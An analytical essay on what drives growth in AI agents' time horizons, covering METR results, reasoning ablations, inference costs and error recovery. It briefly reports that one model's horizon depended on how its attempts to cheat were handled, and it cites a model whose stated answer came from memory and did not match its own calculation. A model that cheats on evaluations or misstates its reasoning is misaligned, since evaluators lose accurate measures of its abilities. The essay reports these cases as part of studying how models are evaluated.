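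Opus 4.6 could do the remaining ten of those 14 tasks, but not consistently. GPT-5 was inconsistent on only about a third of the tasks near its own horizon. The numbers are small, but they suggest that unreliability limited Opus 4.6 more than missing skills did on the longest tasks.

The 80% horizon fits that description. METR initially gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 and a half hours, which it later lowered to about 12 after correcting its analysis, and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes. The first is about 14 times the second, whereas GPT-5's two horizons differ by a factor of five and a half. In the formula for the fitted curve, with logarithms to base 2, the ratio between the two horizons is

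h₅₀ / h₈₀ = 2^(ln 4 / β)

A ratio of 5.5 gives a β of about 0.56, and a ratio of 14 gives about 0.36. With the lower value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.4, compared with about 1.75 for GPT-5. When the curve is this flat, a modest rise in the success rate greatly increases the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This probably explains part of the increase from five hours to 12. At an 80% success rate, the model could handle only tasks of about an hour.

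Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much of either model's training took place in agent environments. The short gap between the releases doesn't rule out new pretraining, because a company can prepare several models in parallel.

### The models of late 2026

For a while after that, METR could hardly rank the leading models. Its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons, and METR (2026) found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

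Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra reached a task length of one working week on the new suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November. In its release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Those cover nearly everything a developer can do to a model, and OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed. OpenAI updated its coding harness at the same time, so customers who saw faster computer use were using both a new model and an updated harness.

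METR's November tests also included work that calls for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Verifiable rewards don't cover such judgement, so one would expect models to be weak on these tasks whichever kind of training had lengthened the horizon.

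### Do mathematics and agent work rise together?

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR looked for the same trend outside software. It estimated how long the tasks in nine existing benchmarks take people, then calculated time horizons from published scores, adjusting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. Some leaderboards give only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to fit both h and β. For those, METR assumed a β of 0.6, roughly the average on its own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce the observed score.

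Models had time horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more on contest mathematics, science questions, competitive programming and METR's software tasks, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. The horizon for contest mathematics was one of the fastest growing, doubling about every three months. Mathematics problems don't require tools, unlike METR's software tasks, so the similar results are some evidence for a shared cause, such as better reasoning or better pretraining.

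Strong reasoning evidently wasn't enough for computer use. METR included OSWorld and WebArena, benchmarks in which agents operate desktop programs and websites. Time horizons there were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind but growing at a similar rate. Models that could handle mathematics problems taking a person an hour or two were managing perhaps a minute or two of office work on a screen. Some of this gap may have come from trouble using the mouse rather than a lack of agency, since OSWorld's makers traced 75% of failures to inaccurate clicks. But agents on WebArena can read a page's underlying structure as text, and their horizons were just as short, so METR concedes that mouse errors may not explain the gap.

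The parallel trends are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. METR drew each trend line through record-setting models only, and the model that holds the record in mathematics may not hold it in software, so the two lines can rise together even when the records belong to different companies' models. METR also warns that the trends are sensitive to its estimates of how long tasks take humans, and that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score, which are the easiest to improve with reinforcement learning.

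Scores for individual models avoid the first of these problems. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the Epoch Capabilities Index into separate indices for mathematics and software. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Astra leads the overall index by 166 to 164. The best model at mathematics is still not the best at software engineering, much as in mid-2025.

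A three-point deficit is small, however, compared with the rise they share. Astra's overall score is more than 23 points above that of o1, which held the record in December 2024. Models mostly improve in both fields at once, though which field improves more varies by company. The shared rise could come from transfer, but we would see the same rise if every developer were doing more of both kinds of training.

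### The forecast of an eight-hour horizon

In August 2025, GPT-5 held the record with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, according to Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Early that year, there had been a plausible argument that horizons might reach eight hours within months, because developers were greatly increasing their reinforcement learning and programming tasks are easy to verify. GPT-5's horizon was short of that by a factor of three and a half.

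Greenblatt estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run, but there had been none of the very large jumps that the argument allowed for. The data also fitted a one-off gain with o3 followed by roughly the old pace. Greenblatt thought GPT-5 probably didn't use a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, which implies that most of its gain over o3 came from reinforcement learning or longer thinking. It took a sizeable scale-up to make the horizon 49% longer.

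Greenblatt therefore expected the length of tasks AI agents can complete to double about every 170 days, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. He also lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

Growth soon outpaced the slower forecast. The horizon doubled slightly more than once in the three and a half months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, both measured on the original suite. It grew by another one and a quarter doublings from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, both measured on the enlarged suite. The total was about 2.3 doublings in six months, compared with barely more than one at a 170-day pace. Opus 4.6's estimate passed eight hours in February 2026, half a year after Greenblatt's check, though the lower end of its interval did not. At the 170-day pace, the horizon would have reached about 15 hours by November 2026. On the new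 suite, the leading models are at about a working week, or around 40 hours if that is taken literally.

Forecasters who had more data were also wrong. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed over 100 hours. The November figure is between the two.

The absence of a jump in August 2025 therefore turned out to be weak evidence that scaled-up reinforcement learning wouldn't produce one. But reinforcement learning did not necessarily cause the jump that came later. Environments in which an agent can practise real software work take time to build, so a six-month delay would be unsurprising if the jump depended on them. Any other improvement that arrived in the winter of 2025–26 would fit the dates equally well.

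Commenters on Greenblatt's post disagreed about what more environments would do. One thought developers might generate them automatically from public code repositories, which could make progress in software engineering fast. Another replied that easy gains from reinforcement learning on code and from longer thinking had already produced the doubling time of about four months, so more environments would sustain that pace rather than increase it. A third expected reinforcement learning to get harder as tasks lengthen, because a model learning eight-month tasks may need more than two months to finish a single attempt. Current horizons are a working week, far short of tasks that long.

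### Training on tasks like METR's

A developer might also lengthen a model's horizon without making it a much better agent in general. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, and that most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering. OpenAI had openly targeted these skills in its Codex models, the post adds. A developer could commission thousands of similar tasks from a data vendor and add them to the training mix. The post argues that METR measures exactly what companies are training for, so the trend may not carry over to other work. It doesn't accuse anyone of training to score well on METR's chart, since companies have commercial reasons to want these skills.

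As a rough estimate, suppose a model solves seven of the 14 tasks and targeted training enables it to solve two more. Its odds of success rise from 7:7 to 9:5, a factor of 1.8. With β at 0.6, the horizon would almost double if those tasks alone determined the curve. METR fits the curve to the whole suite, so the real effect would be smaller, but two extra successes could plausibly account for a fair part of the difference between neighbouring models.

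Some of METR's tasks are private, which makes it harder to train on them but doesn't prevent training on similar tasks. METR found similar trends in mathematics and competitive programming, but these don't refute the objection because developers train heavily on both. In METR's follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic scoring program. This finding and the weak results on November's judgement tasks support a broader version of the objection.

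This objection doesn't weaken the case for crediting agentic training. Practising cybersecurity puzzles with a command line is agentic training, so if it lengthens the horizon, agentic training works. But if the objection is right, the gain spreads less widely to other kinds of task. The horizon would also be a poor guide to autonomy, because a model could reach a longer horizon on METR's measure by practising familiar tasks and still do badly on an unfamiliar project of the same length.

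### What the companies keep private

The most helpful figure, the share of training computation that went to agent environments rather than reasoning problems, is missing for all of these pairs. Outsiders can't infer it by assuming that companies divide their computation efficiently, because none of them seems to know what an efficient division would be. One commenter on Greenblatt's post knew of no papers on the best ratio even for the broader split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Equal time on each would mean about four times as many arithmetic operations in pretraining, but the commenter thought the best ratio might be anything from 1:10 to 40:1.

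Giving outside evaluators access doesn't necessarily inform the public either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. A company would presumably withhold its training mix for the same reason.

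The models in each pair may also differ in size, pretraining data and how long they think. Outsiders can often change at least the thinking time, by running the same model with more or less of it, while its size, data and training stay the same.

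## The same models with reasoning limited or switched off

When the same model runs with more or less thinking, any difference in its scores comes from what it writes while working. This is a cleaner comparison than any between two releases, but it measures the effect of using reasoning, not of having been trained on it. A model trained to solve problems with long chains of thought may have picked up habits and shortcuts that it keeps when it can't think at length.

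Evaluators restrict reasoning in two ways. The stricter one is to make the model answer immediately, with no written working. The milder one is to disable its thinking mode, the separate text it writes before responding. The model can still work through a problem in its reply, and an agent can still write notes between commands.

### Horizons for immediate answers

*Think Fast*, a report from June 2026, applied the severe restriction by testing models that had to answer without a chain of thought. In the earlier counting problem, such a model would have to write 401 straight away. The report used 43 benchmarks and measured their tasks by how long they take people. The models' time horizon was just over 3 minutes, and it doubled every 373 days.

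Over the same 373 days, a horizon that doubles every 196 days, close to METR's long-run rate, grows about 3.7-fold, or 1.9 doublings. Subtracting the one doubling from the total is an unreliable way to estimate how much reasoning contributed, because the result depends on the doubling time used. The remainder is 0.9 doublings at 196 days and 2.4 at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

The subtraction doesn't work because the two horizons were measured on different tasks. The 43 benchmarks consist mostly of questions, while most of METR's tasks require an agent to act. An agent that writes no chain of thought can still run a script, read the error message and edit the script, so its horizon on METR's tasks could be much longer than 3 minutes and could grow at a different rate. The times aren't quite comparable either, since a question can take a person 3 minutes just because one idea is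 slow to come.

The doubling time is also very uncertain, with an interval from 167 to 691 days. At 167 days, immediate answers would be improving faster than METR's long-run trend, and the subtraction would leave nothing to attribute to reasoning. At 691 days, the horizon for immediate answers would grow by only 45% in 373 days.

It is also unclear why immediate answers have improved. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that models can work out more and more in a single pass through the network, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause. The cause may be larger models, in which case this horizon would mostly measure pretraining. But one researcher, posting on a forum, found that many recent models do substantially better on mathematics problems when unrelated filler text comes before the answer, apparently because they do some of their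 working without writing it out. Filler text didn't help models from before 2024.

Some immediate answers may also come from memory. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes a contest problem whose answer was the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model calculated the fraction as 27,903/32,768, whose parts add up to 60,671, but then gave the correct answer, 237. Rephrased contest questions and their solutions had stayed in the training data despite Anthropic's efforts to remove them. Memorised answers need no thinking, so they lengthen the horizon for immediate answers more than any other.

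### What a model keeps when it stops thinking

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, can run with or without its thinking mode. Epoch AI compared both versions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the plausible but unconfirmed assumption that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. It estimated that the older model would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining computation to match the newer one on mathematics and science questions. By this estimate, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain, so the model kept about half of it with thinking switched off.

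Some of that half still came from writing more before answering. Even without its thinking mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as its predecessor. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). Ord plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it used to estimate what it would have scored with only as many tokens as the older model. On difficult school mathematics, reasoning training added 6 percentage points at equal length. Chains of thought up to 30 times as long added another 28, or 82% of the total gain. They accounted for 63% of the gain on graduate-level science questions and 92% on a mock mathematics competition.

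These percentages are useful for working out costs, since they show how much of the gain disappears without paying for the extra tokens. They are less useful for dividing credit between the training and the tokens. Ord acknowledges that the training taught the model to use such long chains productively, and the older model would presumably have wasted most of the extra tokens. The 28 points needed both, so they are as hard to divide as the gains in the invented table of four horizons.

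### Thinking levels on agent tasks

None of those tests involved tools. On agent work, one participant in a forum discussion said that reasoning helps OpenAI's models on software tasks but doesn't seem to help Anthropic's. Another replied that they always use the deepest thinking setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and find that it makes a difference.

Anthropic's own figures mostly support the observation. Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher without its thinking mode on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software issues. Evidence on OpenAI's models is less direct. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord observes from a METR chart that o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5 when all three had only a small token budget, although the newer two have longer horizons when they can use more tokens. OpenAI's later models seem to depend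 on long attempts, but a small budget limits actions as well as reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Newer results for open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fall between these patterns. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives scores for two models without thinking and at two thinking levels. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) tested the smaller model, V4-Flash, on 47 tasks in which an agent builds a video game, always with the same harness and tools.

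| Model and test | None or low | High | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% (none) | 80.6% (64,000-token budget) | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro (harder issues) | 52.0% (none) | 51.6% (64,000-token budget) | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 73.7% (none) | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 73.6% (none) | 79.4% | 80.6% |
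| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, game building | 14.9% (low) | 40.4% | 38.3% |

The benefit ranges from nothing to a near tripling. These gains can be roughly converted into time horizons by assuming the same change in the odds of success across METR's tasks, with β at 0.6. V4-Pro's gain from maximum thinking would then lengthen the horizon by about 60%. Going from low to high effort in game building would lengthen it almost fivefold, although 47 tasks are too few for a reliable estimate. On the same games, maximum effort led to more individual checks passed than high effort, but one fewer game finished and over a third more reasoning tokens used.

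Whether the model thinks at all probably doesn't fully explain the difference between software repair and game building, since V4-Flash wrote an average of nearly 38,000 reasoning tokens per game even at low effort. Building a whole game takes more planning than fixing one reported issue, and there are more ways for an early choice to spoil later work. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Opus 4.5's score rose from 57.8% to 59.3% when Anthropic doubled its thinking budget to 128,000 tokens, a difference about the size of the measurement error.

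A ceiling on the scores can't fully explain why thinking didn't improve Opus 4.5's software repairs, because the model failed almost half of SWE-bench Pro and thinking didn't help there either. One possibility is that the agent's ordinary output served as a chain of thought. It could write a test, run it and learn in seconds what might otherwise have taken thousands of tokens to deduce. Switching off thinking also leaves the model's effort setting in place, which governs the length of responses and tool calls as well as reasoning, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. The version without thinking may therefore still have written long responses and made extensive tool calls.

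A test could also wrongly find that thinking is useless if the harness causes the model's reasoning to be discarded between steps. DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, kept its reasoning while tools returned results but discarded it whenever a new user message arrived. Some harnesses deliver tool results as user messages, so the model had to reconstruct its plan after every step. V4 keeps its reasoning throughout a tool-using session, but *DeepSeek-V4* still recommends the non-thinking mode for such harnesses.

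Even DeepSeek's comparison doesn't show what V4 would be like without reasoning training. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for each thinking mode, with different penalties for length, then merged them into the released model. The mode without thinking therefore had its own training, and much of its ability may come from reinforcement learning on tasks with tools.

### Whether spending at use explains the growth

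If longer thinking accounts for most of the gain on mathematics questions, the growth in time horizons may also come mostly from spending more on each run of a model. Ord argues that much recent progress comes from this spending, and that it will become unaffordable.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that a model needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to gain as much as it would from using 100 times more computation when answering. The estimate relies on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, 100 times more computation when answering raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more training raised it from about 33% to 66%. That is roughly half the slope, so the same gain would take two successive 100-fold increases in training, or 10,000 times more. Epoch AI objects that OpenAI had removed the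 numbers from the horizontal axes, that the slopes depend on a few points, and that better algorithms have more than doubled the slope in smaller experiments. It adds that reinforcement learning has enabled models to complete some tasks, including many of METR's, that the earlier model could not have completed with any amount of computation when answering.

Ord then calculated an hourly rate for agents on METR's tasks by dividing the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the hours a human would need for it. The rate was $350 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour ones. Across the models on METR's chart, those with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord took as moderate evidence that unsustainable spending was driving part of the trend. Ord also warned that the chart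 used o1's prices to estimate the costs of OpenAI's newer models, which may have made them look several times too expensive.

Ryan Greenblatt replies in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that larger tasks cost more whether a person or a model does them. If a model's horizon doubles and it spends twice as much on each task, its cost relative to a human's stays the same, and the horizon can double again in the same way. Spending becomes a limit only if it rises as a share of what a person would cost. Greenblatt suspected that this share stayed steady for most progress in 2025, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He illustrated the point with invented data.

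A forum analyst later tested it on METR's records. On tasks near each model's time horizon, successful attempts by current frontier models cost about 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend across models. Including failed attempts, which may cost more, didn't produce an upward trend either. The horizon still doubled about every three months when spending on each task was capped at 1/32 of the human cost. The analyst also found that Ord's method exaggerates hourly rates by dividing too large a sum by the task length. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but its fitted horizon reaches that range only when the budget exceeds $10 per task, because the fitted curve also depends on expensive successes on much longer tasks.

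METR's David Rein gave a similar account of costs in the AXRP interview with Filan in September 2025. METR then gave each model about 8 million tokens per task, which on the longer tasks was at least ten times cheaper than paying a qualified person. A model might take 10 to 50 actions, reasoning before each, and in many harnesses it proposes several actions and picks the best. Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive eventually. METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon" to compare the costs of agents and people, and The Decoder calls the early results underwhelming.

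The best evidence on Ord's side comes from *More compute, more capability*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the token budget directly. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the leading models' 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the growth trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget than with the smaller one. But over three-fifths of the growth, measured in doublings, remained when every model was limited to 2.5 million tokens.

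AISI's other main finding supports Greenblatt's view. The minimum number of tokens any agent needed for a task rose nearly in proportion to the time the task takes a person, so a task that takes a person twice as long needed 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Those tokens include commands, edits and tool output as well as reasoning. Extra computation at inference can only mean more reasoning on a mathematics question, but an agent may use it mostly to take more steps, which is what models practise in agentic training.

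*METR Time Horizons* pointed out that if Ord were right about the main driver, growth in the horizon should soon slow down. Growth has not slowed so far, and the cost ratios have been steady, which makes Greenblatt's account more convincing for software tasks.

Switching thinking off can therefore show whether a model needs long chains of thought for a given task, but not how it learned to do without them. Opus 4.5 could repair software just as well with its thinking mode off. Two explanations would fit that result equally. Agentic training may have taught the model to find things out by acting. Alternatively, it may have first learned from reasoning training to find the cause of a bug in a long chain of thought, and later learned to recognise such causes immediately. To tell these apart, someone would have to give the same agentic training to two copies of a model, only one of which had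 been through reasoning training, and then test both with the same token budget.

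## How errors accumulate over long tasks and how models recover

A model can complete longer tasks by making fewer mistakes or by fixing more of those it makes. Reasoning training and agentic training might each improve both abilities, so we can't tell from a longer time horizon alone which kind of training produced it. But researchers can measure the two abilities separately in experiments and use simple arithmetic to relate them to task length.

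### The arithmetic of small errors

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, whatever happens on the other steps, and a single error ruins the attempt. The chance of completing n steps is then p multiplied by itself n times. Setting this equal to one half and solving for n gives the number of steps that half of all attempts survive:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.5% the figure is 138 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the number of steps, so each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy, first from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress on short tests can therefore seem to level off while the length of tasks models can manage keeps growing exponentially.

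If the model also repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting damage, the effective error rate falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r).

| Success per step | No errors repaired | Half repaired | 90% repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 69 steps | 138 steps | 693 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 277 steps | 1,386 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 1,386 steps | 6,931 steps |

A model that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 90% of its errors can complete tasks of the same length as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. Repairs take extra steps, but not many when errors are rare.

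If reasoning training raised only p and agentic training raised only r, their effects would multiply and the credit would be easy to divide. Dividing the credit is harder if both raise r. To repair an error, a model has to notice it and then find a fix. Suppose it does each half the time, so that r is 25%. If agentic training raises the chance of noticing to 90%, r becomes 45% and the model lasts 1.4 times as long. If reasoning training instead raises the chance of finding a fix to 90%, the gain is the same. With both, r is 81% and the model lasts 3.9 times as long, about twice what multiplying the separate gains would give. These percentages are invented, but they show one way the two kinds of training could achieve much more together than separately.

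### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same arithmetic to METR's results, counting minutes of human working time instead of steps. If each minute carries the same risk of failure, an agent has a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Under the same assumption, the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter as long (15 minutes compared with 59), a difference Ord considered within the noise.

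Ord inferred from the good fit that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. The second inference doesn't follow, because an agent that makes errors on 2% of steps and repairs half of them produces the same curve as one that makes errors on 1% and repairs none.

The risk may not be constant either. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a correction from Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve:

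p(success) = exp( −(t / λ)ᵏ )

If k is 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant, and if k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The estimates for agents changed little from older models to newer ones. Newer models improved through a higher λ, which stretches the whole curve. Either better steps or better recovery would increase λ.

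A k of 0.6 could mean that an agent is less likely to fail in its second hour than in its first, perhaps because it understands the project by then. But averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty produces the same pattern, as Ord noted in the original paper. Suppose an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, with a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. The agent succeeds on 55% of one-hour tasks. If the risk were also the same across tasks, it would succeed on 9% of four-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 25%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

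Zhao (2026), *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's are compatible with a constant risk of failure within every task whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5 meets that condition, with horizons of 25 and 137 minutes. A rising risk would also fit, so these curves alone can't show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data, the model either always succeeded or always failed. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%. A model that fails the same task every time probably lacks something the task requires, rather than having had bad luck at one of many steps.

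One forum writer attributes failures on long tasks to such gaps. In this account, longer tasks draw more subtasks from a large pool, and an agent's failure rate per subtask is the share of the pool it hasn't yet learned to do. Training on similar subtasks reduces that share, so time horizons grow as developers add relevant data, and practice on software should do little for medical research. The writer concedes that this doesn't easily explain why more thinking raises success rates. A commenter points out that models pass some of METR's hard tasks only sometimes, so missing skills can't explain every failure. The distinction matters for recovery because a second try can correct a slip but rarely supplies a missing skill.

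A model's accuracy on a single step can depend on the length of the whole task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model with its thinking mode on, a chain of simple calculations, each using the previous result. When the task had 24 steps, the model got them all right in 697 of 800 attempts. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b showed a larger drop when the lengths compared were 48 and 96 steps. Most of the effect in Qwen3-8B, and about half in gpt-oss-20b, came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao set the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, Qwen's error rate returned to its earlier level. A harness that checks intermediate results and splits up the work might therefore let models complete longer tasks without any further training, though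 Zhao's tasks involved no tools.

### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests only whether a model can keep carrying out a plan. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On every turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond what is in the prompt.

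Almost all the models tested got the first step right nearly every time. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven small and medium-sized models in this comparison, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. With a fully correct record, the largest models remained nearly perfect for 100 turns, so the length of the text did not explain their decline. But the more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the models did on turn 100, including the largest. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came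 before, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Prompting other models to write out their working didn't remove self-conditioning. Telling models to recheck their totals helped one family early on but used up its context window sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models overthought and made mistakes while rechecking.

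The benefit may also have arisen partly because the experiment deleted the thinking from earlier turns and the models' new thinking didn't refer to their earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped models without thinking, so a harness can provide some of the same protection.

The thinking models became more accurate at each step but no better at recovery. The experiment counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total is already wrong. A model that ignores its past mistakes can keep adding correctly to a wrong total and still fail the task. Ignoring mistakes would be worse in a real project, where an earlier one may have damaged a file.

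Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 added 18 times as many numbers as Gemini, but its METR time horizon was only about three and a half times as long. Steady execution helps, but other things evidently limit models first on METR's tasks.

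To see whether real agents fail in the same way, the researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. In one example, an agent on a shopping site kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers acknowledge that what counts as an error in these records is partly subjective.

### Backtracking inside a chain of thought

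To repair a mistake, a model has to reconsider what it has already done. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied how models learn this in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, one way to make 32 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A model might begin with 30 + 25, see that 55 is too large and try 30 − 25 instead.

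Two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, received the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Qwen already did some checking and backtracking before the training, and its scores rose as it did both more often. Llama did little of either throughout.

The researchers then trained Llama to imitate worked examples that contained backtracking before reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen, and examples with wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones. Examples of similar length filled with placeholder text left Llama at about 30 to 35%, so having more room to write wasn't enough.

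Reasoning training can therefore strengthen backtracking, but only in a model that already backtracks sometimes, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model does in some of its successful attempts. Likewise, if an agent never undoes a bad action on the way to a success, agentic training should have no example of recovery to reward. Imitating transcripts that include repairs could supply the first examples, which is another reason not to credit reinforcement learning with all the improvement that follows it.

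We can't infer from Countdown whether a model that backtracks in text will also recover from errors when it acts. After a failed calculation, the original numbers are all still available, and the model loses only the tokens it spent on the wrong idea.

### How GPT-4 and o1 failed

METR compared GPT-4 and o1 on tasks that do require the models to act. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and assigned each a single cause. The counts alone are misleading because o1 failed less often and on harder tasks. On the HCAST tasks, GPT-4 failed 70% of the time and o1 46%. The right-hand columns scale the counts by these rates, assuming the samples are typical of HCAST failures.

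| Cause of failure | GPT-4, failures | o1, failures | GPT-4, share of all attempts | o1, share of all attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 | 27% | 3% |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 | 18% | 23% |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or logic | 6 | 7 | 14% | 10% |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 | 9% | 9% |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 2% | 1% |

By this rough estimate, the drop in repeated actions is as large as o1's entire improvement. Reasoning errors became only slightly less common, even though o1 had reasoning training and GPT-4 didn't. One possible explanation is that a model that has learned to drop a failing argument also learns to stop running a failing command.

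However, Kwa and colleagues also changed the harness. GPT-4's harness ran whatever command the model wrote next. With o1, the harness prompted the model for a plan and six possible commands, three of which did not use the plan. It then had the model score each command twice and ran the one with the highest average. This makes blind repetition less likely regardless of how the model was trained. The researchers made this change because o1 seemed to struggle to use tools and respond to feedback, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning training had already taught it to recover from failed actions.

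Kwa and colleagues also noticed better recovery starting with GPT-4o, which came out four months before the first reasoning model. In one attempt, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't have a long chain of thought, added code in the wrong place and repeatedly failed to fix it with a text-editing command. Eventually it stopped patching the file and rewrote it from scratch. It had learned to change its approach without the long-form reasoning training that arrived with o1. They suggest that agentic training may explain the faster growth in horizons since 2024, but they don't test this.

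Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, which includes submitting an answer without checking it, often before looking at all the necessary code. That share was higher than GPT-4's, but with so few attempts the increase could be due to chance, or peculiar to o1. o1 rarely repeated a failed action, but it often didn't look for evidence that its answer was wrong. Other models had similar trouble finding information. When a task told agents that a local file explained how to use a programming interface, they typically guessed the commands first and opened the file only after an error.

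### Recovery after a real action

Two datasets from late 2026 measure how well agents recover from errors, with very different results. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found 1,403 errors in recordings of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents fixed 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. One agent looking for a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar, recognised the problem on the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

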